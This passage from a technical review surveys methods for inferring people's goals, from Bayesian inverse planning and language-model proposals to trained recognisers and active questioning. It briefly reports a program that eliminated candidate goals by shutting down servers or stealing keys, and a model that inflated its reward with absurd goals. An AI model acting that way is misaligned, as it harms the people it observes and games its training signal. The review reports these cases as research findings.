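where the first two ratios divide the new rule's value by the old one's. The proposal ratio divides the probability of proposing the old rule from the new one by the probability of the reverse. Zhang and colleagues can't calculate the last two ratios, so they use only the first. They acknowledge that the search then targets a distribution close to the posterior but not exactly equal to it.

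In the kitchen example, suppose a search proposes pasta, soup and jam with the same skewed probabilities at every step. With the full formula, it spends 52% of its time on jam. With the likelihood ratio alone, it spends 57% on pasta, as it would if those skewed probabilities were the prior. Leaving out the other two ratios would be harmless only if the model proposed goals in proportion to their priors, because the two ratios would then cancel. In the Verbalized Particle Posterior, the model also receives the data before it proposes a rule, so the same data can influence both the proposal and its score.

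The other version weights the rules by how well they predict recent examples and resamples them, like a particle filter. Zhang and colleagues compared both versions with an earlier method that keeps revising a single rule. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on the four tasks with yes-or-no labels, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Single rule | Vote of five single rules | Accept or reject | Weight and resample |
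|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 87.2 | 67.2 | 90.6 | 100 |
| Is there a zero? | 78.3 | 91.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Separate two circles | 97.5 | 98.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Separate two clusters | 80.0 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

In the first task, at least one of the five single rules was always right, but the wrong ones outvoted it. Weighting by likelihood fixed this. Rejecting bad rewrites also helped. In a separate test on the same task, accuracy fell from 97% to 75% when the system accepted every rewrite. Both versions took about 15 times as long as a single run.

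These results show that scoring can remove bad proposals, but the scorer has unusually strong evidence in these tasks. Each training set has 100 labelled examples, and one extra mistake lowers the likelihood of a rule by a factor of 19. The skew in the kitchen example distorts the odds between pasta and jam by a factor of only 6.4, so a single extra mistake would outweigh it. An observer who has only seen someone take out a pan and some sugar has much weaker evidence, so the skew can determine which goal they infer.

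The experiments also don't show that the system's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues measure uncertainty by counting the test examples on which the ten rules disagree. The rules never disagreed in the three tasks where the second version was always right. But the ten final rules for the even-sum task included only four different texts, all paraphrases of one rule, so they would have agreed even if that rule were wrong. In a curve-fitting task, one rule received all the weight in the run they examined. Testing calibration would require comparing the stated probabilities with how often the rules were right, including on problems where several rules remain plausible.

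### Which goals language models favour

A few studies have measured how language models' ideas about goals and motives differ from people's. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers and either keeps quiet or reports it. In an earlier study, 201 people had read the story and written why they thought the employee acted that way. Wu and Shi had the language model Gemma 4 12B complete a sentence about the employee's motive 100 times for each version of the story.

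People mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, depending on the version. The model did so in 0% to 1%. When the employee reported the colleagues internally, the model mentioned concern for others in 87% of its answers, while people mentioned it in 49% of theirs.

The model could produce the malicious motive when the story gave a reason for it. When the researchers added a sentence about a grudge, the model mentioned such a motive in 55% to 93% of its answers. A sentence of similar length about moving an armchair had little effect. If a system collects ten proposals without such a cue, and each has a 1% chance of naming a malicious motive, at least one will name it less than 10% of the time. With a 12% chance per proposal, a typical rate for people, that rises to 72%.

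Scoring with a language model may not correct this skew, because the model's ratings can be skewed the same way. Wu and Shi also had models rate possible motives in a similar story about a doctor. When the doctor reported a colleague's fraud, four Claude models rated a wish to harm the colleague 0.08 to 1.71 points lower than people did on a six-point scale. Because the employee and the doctor are fictional, the study can only show that models differ from people, who may themselves be too suspicious. The study also covers only whistleblowing.

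*Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) reports another bias in three open models. When asked what matters for detecting a writer's intent in messages about disasters, all three underestimated the importance of causes within the person, as opposed to the situation.

Wording can also affect which goal a model infers. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) reworded requests by translating them through several languages and back into English. They then divided the variation in the answers into parts due to the user's intent, the wording and chance. Suppose a model suggests budgets of $100 and $140 for two wordings of a request for a cheap trip, and $300 and $340 for two wordings of a request for a luxury one. If there is no random variation, intent accounts for 96% of the variance and wording for 4%.

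Among the five Llama and Gemma models tested, larger ones usually had a higher share for intent, but the gains were uneven and often modest. The measure captures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that infers the same wrong goal from every wording of a request would score well, as long as it gives different answers to different requests. A cultural bias could go unnoticed this way, and none of these three studies compares a model's proposals with the goals of people from different cultures.

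Correcting all these biases would still leave unusual goals hard to find. If one person in 500 has a certain goal and a model proposes it at the same rate, a set of 40 proposals will omit it 92% of the time.

### Deciding when to stop asking for proposals

The robot arm of Fu and colleagues stops asking for proposals once the Good–Turing estimate of coverage reaches 0.95. This estimate is one minus the fraction of proposals that name a goal no other proposal names. If each proposal is set aside in turn and compared with the rest, only these proposals have no match, so their fraction estimates the chance that the next proposal will name a new goal.

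The estimate is unreliable when there are few proposals. If the first two are the same, no goal has come up exactly once, so the estimated coverage is already 100%. In the kitchen example, this would happen 66% of the time, usually with pasta as the only goal on the list. A system that checks the rule after every proposal therefore also needs a minimum number of proposals.

The result also depends on how the system groups different wordings. If it counts four paraphrases among 40 proposals as new goals, coverage falls by 0.1 and the system may keep asking. If it groups different goals together, it stops too early.

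Even a perfect estimate would describe only the model's proposals, not whether the list contains the person's goal. Pasta and soup make up 95% of the proposals, so a list with only these two meets the target. But it omits jam, which makes up the other 5% and has more than half of the posterior probability. To find out how often the list contains the right goal, researchers would have to ask people what they wanted and check whether their answers are on the list.

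### "Something else" as a hypothesis

Statisticians have long discussed adding a catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something not on the list. Mayo (2014), in *G.A. Barnard*, reproduces an exchange about it from a 1962 book. George Barnard argued that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data, so probabilities that add up to one over a list are misleading. Leonard Savage replied that one can always complete the list with "something else", and that this works as long as one can honestly consider that addition improbable.

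Barnard objected that "something else" doesn't predict anything. The hypothesis that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half, but heads has no definite probability if "something else" is true. In goal inference, the likelihood of the catch-all is the average probability of the observed actions over all the unlisted goals, weighted by how common each goal is. Calculating this average requires a list of those goals, which the observer doesn't have.

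In the kitchen, suppose the list contains only pasta and soup, and the observer gives "something else" the remaining prior of 0.2. Its posterior depends almost entirely on the likelihood that the observer makes up for it:

| Assumed likelihood of "something else" | Posterior of "something else" |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 |

The odds between pasta and soup remain five to six in every row. Dennis Lindley took this as a reason not to worry. In his view, a posterior describes only the hypotheses suggested so far, and new ones can be added later. Barnard answered that two such probabilities aren't comparable if they depend on different lists. Barnard's point matters for an assistant that acts whenever a goal's probability exceeds 0.8, since a goal can pass this threshold merely because its best rival is missing from the list.

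When someone thinks of jam, the observer can take jam's prior out of the catch-all and calculate how well jam explains everything it has seen so far. This restores the correct posteriors and leaves the odds between pasta and soup unchanged. But the observer still needs a signal for when to look for new goals.

### Detecting that no goal fits

The "unspecified goal" of Ma and colleagues provides such a signal, because the system can calculate the likelihood of this catch-all by having a language model role-play a person with no stated goal. At the start of a conversation, it is the only goal on the list. If it still explains the latest reply best after the system has added new goals, the system takes no action.

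In the kitchen example, the unspecified goal would ideally give the pan and sugar their average probability over everything people cook, which is 0.23 if the only possibilities are pasta, soup and jam. The pan and sugar have a likelihood of 0.1 under pasta and 0.2 under soup, both below 0.23, so a list without jam triggers a search for new goals, but a list with jam doesn't because their likelihood under jam is 0.6.

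The signal can fail when a wrong goal fits fairly well. If the likelihood of soup were 0.3, the average would be 0.26, and soup would rank above the unspecified goal even though the missing goal fits twice as well as soup does.

Ma and colleagues tested whether adding the unspecified goal interferes with ordinary inference. In their multiple-choice test, adding it lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points with the smaller language model and by 1.9 with the larger one. The right answer was always on the list, so the test shows that false alarms are rare but does not measure how often the method detects a missing goal.

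In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use the noisy-rational formula instead. Most methods fix β, which sets how strongly a person favours efficient actions, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the goal. If the person's behaviour looks almost random under every hypothesis, the most probable β is low for each one, and the robot concludes that its hypotheses don't cover what the person wants.

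Suppose a walker between two doors takes six steps east and four steps west while picking up litter. The best-fitting β is 0.2 for the east door and 0 for the west door, so neither door explains the path. When β is 0, every action is equally probable, so random behaviour in effect serves as a catch-all hypothesis with a definite likelihood.

Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup from a cupboard to a table with a laptop on it. The robot's hypotheses covered moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from the laptop.

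| What people tried to do | Could the robot represent it? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right concern, with high confidence for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in every hypothesis |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High confidence in the laptop hypothesis for some demonstrations |
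| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration in the example shown |

The third row shows a missed warning, because some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so a wrong hypothesis explained them well. Similarly, if a walker goes straight to a noticeboard beside the east door, nothing in the path shows that the door is the wrong goal. In the fourth row, the right hypothesis was available, but confidence was low because people lowered the cup gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. All 12 demonstrations together did point to the table. Low confidence can therefore mean that the goal is missing, that the person is clumsy or that the model of good behaviour is wrong.

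### Responding to a poor fit

Bobu and colleagues recommend that a robot sharing a task with a person ask what the person wants when it finds no good explanation for their behaviour. They suggest that a robot that works alone and gets an occasional push may ignore pushes it can't explain. Their robot estimates the probability that a push reflects a concern it can represent, and changes its goals in proportion. If the probability is 0.1, it makes a tenth of the usual change.

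In one example, the robot could represent only the distance to the table, and a person kept pushing its arm to make it hold a cup upright. A robot with a fixed β changed its preferred distance to the table and began to move erratically. The new method mostly prevented this by ignoring the pushes, which protected what the robot had already learned. But the person still couldn't teach the robot to hold the cup upright, because it couldn't represent that goal.

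The robot arm of Fu and colleagues returns control when the person steers away from every listed goal, but this is a weak test for a missing goal if the list is long. If the movements for the listed goals pointed in random directions, a movement towards an unlisted goal would point away from every goal on a list of three one time in eight, and on a list of five one time in 32. The robot would have more chances to detect the mismatch as the person kept steering.

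Adding hypotheses makes the right goal more likely to be on the list but makes a missing goal harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues expect the same problem with richer sets of hypotheses, where some hypothesis can explain almost any single action. A robot would then need to see much more varied behaviour before it could tell that no one hypothesis explains all of it.

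## Trained recognisers compared with explicit inverse planning

A planner also takes longer to evaluate a longer list of hypotheses, and the person keeps acting in the meantime. Amortised inference moves most of this computation to a training stage. Researchers train a network on many examples of behaviour. Given a new sequence of actions, the network can then output a goal, or probabilities for several goals, with little further computation.

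If training takes T seconds and the network then saves s seconds per case, training saves time overall only after T/s cases. It can be worthwhile even for fewer cases, because developers can train a network overnight but an assistant can't keep a person waiting in the middle of a task. The network may do badly with people, places or goals that its training examples didn't cover. A planner needs no examples, but it needs a correct description of the available actions and of how people choose among them.

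### Early recognisers

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of agents in small grid worlds. They chose amortised inference because an observer has to keep up with the agent. ToMnet summarises an agent's past behaviour and current path, and uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next. When an agent had made a long trip to reach an orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek orange again from any starting point. When an agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would take the nearest one again.

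In the simplest test of ToMnet, the training examples took the place of a prior. Each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. In one population, most agents nearly always repeated the same action, while agents in another were much more random. After an agent has stepped left once, the probability under Bayes' rule that it will do so again is 0.96 if it comes from the first population and 0.25 if it comes from the second. ToMnet came close to the Bayesian answer for the population it had trained on, but made worse predictions about agents from other populations. Training on a mixture of populations largely solved this.

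In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022) trained a value function for each goal that estimates how useful each action is for reaching that goal. To recognise a goal, their program can add up each function's values for the observed actions and pick the goal with the highest total. This needs no planner at recognition time, but a list of 807 words would require 807 rounds of training. GRAIL, a later system by Elhadad and colleagues, can compare the observed actions with all its models in one batch of calculations, but it also needs a model for each goal.

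Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, avoided this by predicting the parts of a goal. Their network, GRNet, takes the names of the observed actions as input and scores every possible fact from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be part of the goal. With 22 blocks there are 506 facts, such as "A is on B". GRNet then adds up the scores of the facts in each listed goal and picks the goal with the highest total, so a user can change the list without retraining. The total isn't a probability, and it favours goals with many facts, so a goal with four facts that score 0.3 each beats a goal with two that score 0.5 each.

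In six planning domains, GRNet identified 53–77% of goals from 30% of the actions, compared with 39–69% for a landmark method. GRNet took 0.06 seconds per case, and the landmark method took 1.16. If preparing the data and training the network took a day, GRNet would save time overall after about 79,000 cases. It also needed 55,000 solved examples per domain, which the researchers generated with a planner. When it was trained on a fifth of the examples, its accuracy in one domain fell below 40%, even when it was given 70% of the actions. GRNet can't handle actions or facts that are missing from its training data.

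### Rewarding a language model for explaining actions

These networks learn from examples labelled with the right goal, and such labels are hard to collect for people in their homes. *MindZero* (2026) presents a way to train a language model without them. The model reads a record of someone's actions and writes several goals with a probability qᵢ for each. The training program then calculates a reward:

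reward = Σ qᵢ ln[P(actions | gᵢ) × P(gᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ

The first sum is high when the model gives most of the probability to goals that are plausible in advance and explain the actions well. The second part is the entropy of the probabilities, which is higher when the model spreads probability over several goals.

The reward approximates Bayesian inference because, by Bayes' rule, the product in square brackets equals P(gᵢ | actions) × P(actions). If the list contains every possible goal, the reward is therefore

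ln P(actions) − Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / P(gᵢ | actions))

The model can't change the first term. The sum that follows is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities from the posterior, so the reward is highest when the model outputs the posterior.

In the kitchen example with the pan and sugar, the priors and likelihoods give these rewards:

| Probabilities for pasta, soup and jam | First sum | Entropy | Reward |
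|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22, 0.26, 0.52 (the posterior) | −2.49 | 1.02 | −1.47 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −2.64 | 1.10 | −1.54 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −2.12 | 0 | −2.12 |

Without the entropy term, the best policy would be to put all the probability on jam.

The reward also trains the model to propose good goals. If the model can list only two, the highest possible reward is −1.71 for soup and jam but −2.21 for pasta and soup, so including jam allows a higher reward. However, the formula counts each item on the list separately. Listing jam twice with probability 0.5 each would score −1.43, higher than the correct posterior, so the program has to merge duplicates before calculating the reward. Merging is easier in MindZero than in free text because MindZero's goals follow a fixed format.

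For each moment in the training data, the model produces 32 different answers, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. In a grid world, a planner calculates the likelihoods and the prior is uniform. In a simulated household, a much larger language model estimates both the likelihoods and the prior, so the trained model learns from those estimates instead of from a planner.

### MindZero as a household helper

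In the grid world, a person wants to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other, which gives 28 possible goals. In the household, a goal specifies one of five tasks, a destination, and how many of each of 11 kinds of object the person needs. Even with at most three of each kind, there are more than four million combinations of objects. MindZero proposes two goals at a time in the grid world and ten in the household, and a helper robot acts on them.

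The tests measured speedup, which is the time the person needs alone divided by the time with help, minus one. A speedup of 19.1% means a task of 100 steps takes 84. The best version of MindZero reached 24.5% in the grid world, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash reached 0% because they kept changing their guesses and the helper kept changing direction. MindZero's prompt included a hint that the person would pick up the nearer object first. The other models didn't get this hint, so training may not account for all the difference.

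In the household, training raised the speedup with Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 2.3% to 19.1%, compared with 17.7% for Gemini-3-Flash. The large model that supplied the rewards reached only 12.3% when it proposed goals itself, which suggests that it was better at judging goals than at generating them. The researchers trained on only 20 household episodes and tested on 16. One of the two test apartments also appeared in training, so the results are limited evidence of performance in unfamiliar homes.

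Removing parts of the method reduced the speedup:

| Version | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 19.1% |
| No prior | 17.0% |
| One hypothesis instead of ten | 10.3% |
| No entropy term | 5.2% |

Without a prior, the model could raise its reward by adding every item in the home to a goal, because any object the person picked up would then be part of that goal. A properly calculated likelihood would be lower for such goals. If someone wants only a plate, they will take the plate first, but if they want ten equally convenient items, the probability of starting with the plate is one in ten. The language model's likelihood estimates apparently didn't account for this, and a prior that gave absurd collections a low probability compensated.

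The last two rows of the table are harder to explain. The entropy of a single hypothesis is always zero, so both versions reward the model for finding one best goal. The difference between their results may be partly due to chance, since there were so few episodes.

Twelve students also did four household tasks at a computer with different helpers. The average speedup was 2.6% with the untrained small model, 19.7% with MindZero and 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash. The difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.24), but the standard errors were above six percentage points, so the study couldn't have detected a moderate difference.

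A MindZero model with three billion parameters answered 77.8% of the household questions in MMToM-QA correctly. AutoToM scored 51.0% with the same underlying model and used five times as much computation. It scored 80.2% with Gemini-3-Flash. MindZero had an advantage because it was trained on the benchmark's own training episodes, which the researchers had turned into similar two-choice questions.

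### Asking a general-purpose language model

An observer can also describe the actions to a language model and ask it for the goal, without any special training. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* tested this on the same problems as landmark scoring, each with about 14 listed goals. The models had to give each goal a probability and return the most probable one, or several if they tied. An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the language models and the landmark method.

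| Actions seen | Landmarks | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 67 | 47 | 44 |
| 30% | 59 | 69 | 37 | 32 |
| 50% | 69 | 77 | 45 | 36 |
| 70% | 87 | 86 | 55 | 38 |
| 100% | 99 | 97 | 79 | 45 |

Ties inflate the scores in the first row. Given a tenth of the actions, GPT-OSS returned 4.9 goals on average and GPT-5.4 returned 4.6, and picking that many at random would include the right one about a third of the time. The landmark method returned 1.3. If tied goals share the credit, so that a correct answer with five tied goals earns a fifth of a point, the landmark method leads with 39%, followed by GPT-OSS with 28%, GPT-4o with 16% and GPT-5.4 with 15%. GPT-5.4 seems to get worse between 10% and 30% of the actions because it returned fewer goals, but its score with divided credit rose from 15% to 22%.

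GPT-4o gained almost nothing from seeing the whole plan. It seems to have relied on how plausible the goals looked and made little use of the actions. GPT-OSS used the evidence much better, although it is a small model that can run on a single graphics card. It wrote about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem before answering, compared with 1,200 for GPT-5.4. This fits the earlier finding that o3, which also reasons at length, could do well without a planner. However, GPT-OSS took around two minutes per problem on the researchers' computer, while the landmark method took about three seconds.

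The prompt didn't tell the models that some actions were missing from the record, which put them at a disadvantage. A few answers rejected the sequence as impossible. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, but newer models may do better. Every problem also listed the candidate goals, so the test doesn't show whether the models could have proposed the right ones themselves.

### Predicting a house block by block

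Predicting parts of a goal, as GRNet does, can remove the need for a list. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a simplified version of Minecraft. The person can see a blueprint of the house, but the assistant sees only what the person does. Each of the 1,100 locations in the building area can hold one of ten types of block, including air. Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals at over 10⁴⁰⁰.

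The network gives ten probabilities for each location, so its prediction for the whole house is only 11,000 numbers. These are enough for choosing where to build because the reward adds up block by block. A correct block earns one point and a wrong one loses a point. If a location has a 0.7 probability of being brick, placing a brick there earns 0.4 points on average (0.7 − 0.3).

Separate probabilities for each location can't represent how the locations depend on one another. Suppose a wall is equally likely to be all brick or all wood. The network gives each material a probability of 0.5 in every location, just as it would for a random mixture. But it makes new predictions after every action, so when the person places one brick, its prediction for the whole wall can change. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high, and after the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed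 the others.

The assistant trains with a simulated builder. Its network learns to predict the finished house and the builder's next action, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible future actions and choose what to do. After training, the assistant did equally well without the search, so the network had learned to plan as well as to infer the goal. Its house predictions tended to overfit to the most recent training examples, so the researchers added a penalty for moving far from earlier predictions.

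The choice of simulated builder matters for the same reason the likelihood matters in inverse planning. A noisy-rational builder predicted people's individual actions poorly and finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42%. The researchers instead added some planning to a model that imitated recordings of five people. This builder finished 44% in the same time and predicted people's actions much better.

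On houses that weren't in the training set, AssistanceZero built 26% of the structure and reduced the simulated builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built only 3%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. All the houses came from one collection, so it isn't clear how well AssistanceZero would help with other structures, such as bridges.

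### Accuracy and calibration on the same data

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) compared a trained network with Bayesian inverse planning. The simulated pedestrians walked to one of 24 places, and each had its own preferences and beliefs about which were open. Both methods could use the pedestrian's earlier trips. The inverse planner also had a good model of how the pedestrians moved, which the network had to learn from 2,040 trips. The table shows how often each method picked the right destination when the pedestrians had combinations of beliefs that didn't occur in training.

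| Path seen | Network, familiar pedestrians | Planner, familiar pedestrians | Network, new pedestrians | Planner, new pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19% | 25% | 17% | 30% |
| 50% | 34% | 34% | 38% | 40% |
| 75% | 48% | 48% | 52% | 58% |
| 100% | 52% | 94% | 56% | 94% |

When both the pedestrians and their beliefs were familiar, the network was ahead by about two percentage points between 40% and 60% of the path. Habits matter most at that stage, because the route still fits several destinations. The large gap at the end is partly due to a design fault. The network averages over all steps of the path, so the final step, at the destination itself, has little influence.

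Accuracy doesn't measure whether a recogniser is overconfident. Anschel and Keren compared WoRD with a trained classifier and a particle filter on recordings of vehicles at roundabouts and pedestrians at intersections. Vehicles that will take different exits follow the same curve at first, so a good observer should stay uncertain during that stretch. WoRD picked the right exit 71% of the time, compared with 63% for each of the other two methods.

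They also report that the classifier gave a wrong exit a probability of at least 0.92 in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for WoRD. The 48% figure can't be right as defined, because the classifier was also correct in 63% of cases, and the two add up to more than 100%. The Brier score, which averages the squared errors of all the probabilities, is safer evidence. Lower scores are better, and WoRD scored 0.22, the particle filter 0.31 and the classifier 0.32. In the easiest simulation, where paths separated early, the classifier and WoRD had nearly equal scores (0.12 and 0.13), and the classifier was right more often.

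Anschel and Keren blame the classifier's overconfidence on cross-entropy, the standard measure of error in training classifiers, but it more likely comes from fitting the training data too closely or from unfamiliar locations. If three quarters of the vehicles on a curve take the same exit, average cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier gives that exit a probability of 0.75. Every roundabout in the test was also new to the classifier. The published tests of MindZero measure accuracy and speedup, so they don't show whether its probabilities are calibrated.

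### Unfamiliar goals and visible reasons

A planner can evaluate a new goal as soon as someone describes it in terms of known facts and actions. Most trained recognisers are more limited. The network of Doering and colleagues needs further training to add a twenty-fifth place, and MindZero's household format can't express "repair the sink". AssistanceZero can predict houses it has never seen, but only as arrangements of familiar blocks. A general-purpose language model accepts almost any description of a goal, but the results for GPT-4o show that it may not use the evidence well.

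It is also easier to find out why a planner favours a goal than why a trained recogniser does, because the observer can see which actions would have wasted effort under each goal. Doering and colleagues tried to make a network easier to explain in a similar way. Their network first estimates a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then predicts the destination from these estimates and the current path. If a user marks a place as closed in the estimated beliefs, the predicted probability that the pedestrian is going there usually falls.

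The network's estimates of pedestrians' beliefs were often wrong. Its F1 score was 0.33 out of 1 for identifying places that pedestrians wrongly believed to be closed. A version without the belief estimates predicted destinations about equally well, so the estimates may reveal little about how the network reaches its answer.

Language models can explain their answers, but the explanation may not match how the model reached the answer. In the zero-shot study, the models gave their probabilities before their reasons. GPT-4o once justified its choice by stating that none of the listed goals mentioned a certain block, when several did. It also tended to favour the first goal on the list.

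### Combining training with planning

In *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition*, Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023) added a classifier trained on observed behaviour to two planning-based recognisers. In a real-world setting, the combination was more accurate than planning or training alone, especially after only a few observations. A few actions give little evidence of wasted effort, so knowing what people usually do is particularly useful at that stage.

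WoRD combines the two approaches differently. It trains a network to model how people move towards a given destination, then uses Bayes' rule to infer which destination is likely. For each candidate, the network generates paths and steers them towards the observed positions, and the program scores how well they fit. The network replaces a hand-written model of movement, but the prior and the list of candidates stay separate from it. The published formula doesn't use importance weights to correct for the steering, so the result is only approximately a posterior. When the true destination is missing from the list, WoRD tends to spread probability across the candidates, whereas an older method based on Kalman filters concentrates it on a wrong one.

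A trained network could also supply the proposals for a particle filter, with a planner to score them. If the network reduced four million combinations of household objects to ten, the planner would evaluate only those ten. The household version of MindZero already uses a particle filter to track its proposals over time. To correct for skew in the network's proposals, the filter would need the probability that the network proposes each goal. This is easy to calculate if the network gives separate probabilities for each part of a goal, as AssistanceZero's does, because the probability of a whole house is then the product of the probabilities of its blocks. With 1,100 locations, however, the importance weights would vary so much that the filter might need an impractical number of proposals.

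## Asking questions to narrow the possible goals

Most of the methods described so far work with whatever evidence the person provides. An observer can often get better evidence by moving to where it can see more, changing something and watching the reaction, or asking a question. Choosing such actions in order to infer a goal is called active goal recognition. Each action takes time or effort, so the observer also has to decide whether the information is worth having.

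### How much an answer can reveal

Expected information gain is the average fall in entropy that a question or observation should bring. With H for entropy, in bits if the logarithm has base 2,

expected information gain = H now − Σ P(answer) × H after that answer

Suppose a builder in Block Words could be spelling any of 807 equally likely words. The entropy is log₂ 807, or 9.66 bits. A yes-or-no question removes at most one bit on average. The observer needs at least ten such questions to be sure of finding the word, because nine have only 512 possible combinations of answers. Asking "Does it contain an S?" removes one bit on average if half the words contain one, but only 0.47 bits if a tenth do. Asking "What are you spelling?" can remove all 9.66 bits.

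### When information doesn't help

A question can be informative without being useful, because the value of information is how much the observer can expect the outcome to improve by acting on the answer. Suppose a principal is making tomato soup with probability 0.4, tomato salad with probability 0.4 or fruit salad with probability 0.2, and the assistant can fetch either tomatoes or strawberries.

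| Question | Information gain (bits) | Chance of fetching the right thing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80% |
| "Hot or cold?" | 0.97 | 80% |
| "Sweet or savoury?" | 0.72 | 100% |

Asking "Sweet or savoury?" provides less information than asking "Hot or cold?", but it is more useful because the answer removes every mistake, while tomatoes remain the best choice whether the answer is hot or cold. Without the question, fetching tomatoes is wrong one time in five. If each mistake wastes ten minutes, asking "Sweet or savoury?" saves two minutes on average, so it is worth asking if it takes less than two minutes.

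### Choosing when and where to look

Looking can also take time away from the observer's own work, as in *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019). In one test, a person walks along a corridor to one of 21 doors, which only the observer can open. At each step, the observer can earn 10 points by working or lose 2 points by checking where the person is, so checking leaves it 12 points worse off than working. Opening the right door when the person has reached it earns 100 points, and a wrong attempt loses 100.

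The best policy was to work for the first few steps, look once, and then open the door if the person was waiting or go back to work otherwise. An early look reveals little because the person has hardly moved. This policy earned 205 points on average, compared with 157 for only working and 68 for only trying to help. When looking carried no penalty, the average was 223. The solver could not handle versions of the tests with more than about 6,000 possible situations, so the approach needs approximations in larger settings.

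Shvo and McIlraith (2020), also in *Active Goal Recognition*, decided what to check by using landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true. In their example, police want to know whether a suspect is leaving the city by plane, train or bus. The suspect has to pass the library to reach the airport but not the stations, so the police send a drone to the library. In general, the program checks for landmarks that belong to the fewest remaining goals.

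In seven test domains, this observer settled on the right goal earlier than a passive one, by 5% to 22% of the recorded observations. In a grid with locked doors, after a fifth of the observations, this observer still had 10% of the wrong goals to rule out, while the passive observer had 80%. The comparison did not include the time that extra checks take, and the people being observed always followed optimal plans.

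In the experiments, when the program was free to use any action, it sometimes eliminated goals by making them impossible, for example by shutting down servers or stealing keys. Shvo and McIlraith prevented this by removing every action that could affect a landmark.

An observer can also learn from seeing nothing. Suppose a person is equally likely to be heading for a green door or a purple one, and a monitor would detect 80% of people heading for the green door and 10% of those heading for the purple one. If the monitor detects nothing, the probability that the person is heading for the green door falls from 0.5 to 0.18. Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, built this kind of inference into an observer that moves around a grid.

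Using silence as evidence improved the results no matter how the observer moved. Planning further ahead helped less reliably. In the hardest large grids, an observer that moved towards the person's most likely position ended up giving the true goal a probability above one half in 60% of cases. An observer that searched through possible future observations did so in only 30%, perhaps because it could search only about four steps ahead. Each test had just three possible goals, always including the true one.

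### Language models that interview people

Conversation allows a much wider choice of questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced an approach called GATE, in which GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes and then predicted their answers to new cases. The questions were yes-or-no, open-ended, or about invented examples, such as whether a person would read a certain article. The 388 participants answered questions about news articles, when stealing bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a program should accept.

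In six of ten comparisons, interviews led to better final predictions than descriptions people wrote themselves. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three domains, although the difference for moral judgements wasn't statistically significant. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description. But GPT-4 chose its questions without an explicit measure of its uncertainty.

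*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) added such a measure. In its system, OPEN, a language model lists ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and a particle filter tracks how much a person cares about each one. Every question asks the person to choose between two options with two features each, so there are 990 possible questions. The program picks the one with the highest expected information gain, and the language model puts it into ordinary English.

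With about 40 people in each condition, OPEN's questions led to better predictions than comparisons the language model chose. But when a language model made the predictions, its own open-ended questions worked far better than either kind of comparison. OPEN did best overall because its particle filter predicted better than the language model did. OPEN could use only answers about its ten features, so a reader who cared mainly about who wrote an article could not have conveyed this.

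Newer systems apply similar calculations to goals written in words. *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer an ambiguous request, groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy. It then simulates the user's reply to each possible question and chooses the question that reduces this entropy most. If all the models misunderstand the request in the same way, the entropy is zero and no question appears useful.

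REVOIR, the assistant that Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) present in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, uses the value of information instead. It works as follows:

1. A language model proposes possible intents and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
2. For each candidate question, the system picks an intent, simulates that user's answer and updates the weights.
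3. It estimates how well its best action would then serve the user.
4. It asks the best question only if the benefit, after subtracting the user's effort, is greater than that of acting immediately.

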